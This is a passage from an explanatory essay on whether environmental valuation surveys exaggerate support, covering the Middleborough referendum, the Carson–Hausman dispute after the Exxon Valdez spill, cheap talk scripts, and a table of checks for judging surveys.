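Dropping the doubters is also unsound in principle, because they voted in the referendum too. If the believers voted on the ballot as they had in the survey, about 38% of the doubters must have voted yes to produce the town's 53.5%, compared with 26% in the survey. On this rough estimate, some doubters switched from no in the survey to yes on the ballot, but most of the difference between doubters and believers was a real difference of opinion about the surcharge, which a researcher also loses by dropping the doubters.

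Whitehead and Cockerill randomly varied the tax in a survey about water conservation in North Carolina, and found that people's belief in the survey's influence also depends partly on how they vote. As in the Quebec wetlands survey, keeping only people who believe the survey has influence may therefore raise the yes share automatically. Vossler and Watson checked for hidden traits that might affect both whether people were in the sample and how they voted, and found no significant evidence of any.

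In the laboratory, people who thought their votes didn't count voted yes too often. In one treatment of *Bridging the Gap between the Field and the Lab*, the experimenters held three-quarters of the votes. Of the 18 participants who expected those votes to decide the outcome, two-thirds voted yes, compared with about a third in the binding referendum. In Middleborough, however, people who thought the survey was pointless voted no. The theory allows both results, but a correction that assumes people always exaggerate their support would have made the Middleborough survey less accurate.

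Campaigning doesn't seem to have made much difference to the survey answers. The researchers sent 1,250 questionnaires before any press coverage and 750 after it began. *The Role of Consequentiality in the External Validation of Stated Preference Methods*, a thesis on the same survey, found no sign that the information biased the answers. The campaign was only a few editorials and flyers, though, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a hard-fought one.

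Some comparisons with ballots have been less favourable. Researchers who compared survey answers with voting records in the Swiss canton of Zurich found a strong upward bias, possibly because many respondents hadn't thought realistically about their budgets.

### The dispute over hypothetical bias

The argument about whether these surveys exaggerate became heated after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. A survey led by Carson for the state of Alaska estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid another such spill. Jerry Hausman and two other economists estimated the direct loss from cancelled recreation at $4 million. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson 2012) reports that Exxon then held a conference on research it had sponsored, which concluded that the surveys were unreliable. Hausman edited the conference volume.

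Hausman (2012) went from "dubious" about the surveys in the 1990s to "hopeless" in *Contingent Valuation*, which appeared in the same journal issue as Carson's paper. He argues that decades of research have failed to solve three problems, including hypothetical bias, and that respondents often have no stable preferences to report. He thinks they mostly invent their answers on the spot. Until researchers solve these problems, he would give the surveys no weight in public decisions and would rely instead on elected politicians and on experts who work out what it costs to restore a damaged place.

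Carson replies that leaving an unspoiled coast out of a cost-benefit analysis values it at zero, while banning all development there treats it as priceless. Many of the oddities that critics find in surveys also occur in real markets, including the large gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. Hausman's alternative also leaves open whether people value a coast at more than the cost of restoring it.

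Carson and Groves argue that "hypothetical bias" is an ill-defined idea. They dismiss most of the evidence for it because that evidence comes either from votes that nobody will act on or from surveys about donations and new products, which give people an incentive to say yes.

They then note that surveys exaggerate donations and purchases of new products, but that survey estimates for goods people use are, if anything, slightly lower than estimates based on what people spend. Polls taken close to elections also predict the results well. Carson and Groves's theory predicts this mixture, which would not occur if respondents always answered honestly or always exaggerated.

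This is a good argument, but the remaining evidence is thin for the cases where surveys are most needed. People who answer a poll the week before an election have usually made up their minds already. Estimates based on spending exist only for places people visit. The ballots in Corvallis, North Scituate and Middleborough were about local projects with modest costs. Hausman worries about surveys of distant coasts that respondents will never see, and Carson notes that the United States has no national referendums on such things.

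Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, can't settle the dispute either. In one set of 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to actual values was only 1.35, though some ratios were far higher. Vossler and McKee report that the gaps tend to be smallest for yes-or-no questions about willingness to pay. But these averages combine donations, private goods and public goods, so they partly reflect which goods researchers chose to study. A 35% bias is also small compared with the effect of some statistical choices. In the 120 data sets that Whitehead and colleagues assembled in 2025, switching formulas could triple the average value.

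The two camps were still arguing in 2024. Haab and colleagues answered Hausman in *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013). Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2016), in *From Curious to Pragmatically Curious*, agreed that much work remained but stressed the limits of current methods. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, accepts that an earlier criticism of Desvousges, Mathews and Train contained a mistake, but says correcting it changes none of the conclusions. Rheinberger and Schläpfer, who doubt that respondents believe the levies in most surveys, still consider Hausman's verdict too drastic.

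Official practice has been closer to Carson's view. The 1993 NOAA panel accepted that good surveys could be "the starting point of a judicial process" for assessing damage. Carson reports that the Environmental Protection Agency has used survey values to estimate the benefits of the Clean Water Act and of individual rules under it.

### Warning people not to exaggerate

Many researchers add a warning, called a "cheap talk" script, to reduce hypothetical bias. The best-known script, by Cummings and Taylor, tells respondents that more people say yes in surveys than vote yes when they have to pay. It brought hypothetical votes into line with real ones in laboratory experiments.

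Carson and Groves think it is unclear why such a script should work. If voting truthfully is a dominant strategy, information about other people shouldn't change C's vote. A script that does change it must have changed what C thinks about the barrier or the bill, or made C think more carefully. Only more careful thinking is an improvement, and the script might instead make C suspect that earlier supporters regretted their votes because the barrier was no good.

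Some researchers prefer a softer script that doesn't mention other respondents and asks people to check that they can afford the levy. This could reduce careless answers. But it directs attention to the cost and not the benefits, so it will tend to lower the estimates whether or not they were too high.

A lower estimate is often the only evidence that a script has worked, and it isn't enough. In Middleborough, a script that cut the yes share by five points would have turned a roughly correct forecast of 50.7% into a wrong forecast of defeat. Tests are stronger when researchers have something to compare the answers with. Mozumder and Berrens had assigned the values themselves, so they could tell that their script removed a real bias. Carson and Groves describe the results from other surveys as erratic.

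Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, is more optimistic, concluding that several methods can reduce or eliminate the bias. But Loomis says that people overstate their values in some settings and not in others. A researcher who doesn't know whether people overstate their values in a survey's setting can't know whether to use a script.

### Checks for a survey or referendum

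Most readers of a survey or referendum have no second vote to compare it with, but they can look for signs that the conditions for truthful voting have failed. These signs often show which way the result is likely to be wrong.

| Check | Visible sign of failure | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Does everyone have to pay if the proposal passes? | The question asks people to "contribute", or many voters don't pay the tax in question | Too many yes votes |
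| Could the answers affect a decision? | The survey describes itself as hypothetical, or many respondents say nobody will listen | Either direction |
| Is this the only offer? | Earlier proposals came back cheaper after a defeat, or a rival plan is in the news | Too few yes votes if people expect a better deal |
| Do people believe the levy? | Support hardly falls as the levy rises, or people say they expect a different bill | Either direction |
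| Did each person vote only once? | The estimate changes when the researcher uses only the first answers | Depends on the later questions |
| What happened to undecided answers? | The majority changes when they count as no | Too high a yes share if the researcher left them out |
| Do the respondents resemble the voters? | Few people replied, or nobody checked who voted | Either direction |

A result that fails one of these checks can still be useful if the error biases it against the conclusion. For example, if a majority votes for a barrier even though residents had good reason to hope for a cheaper one, the share who support it at that levy is probably at least as high as the share who voted for it.
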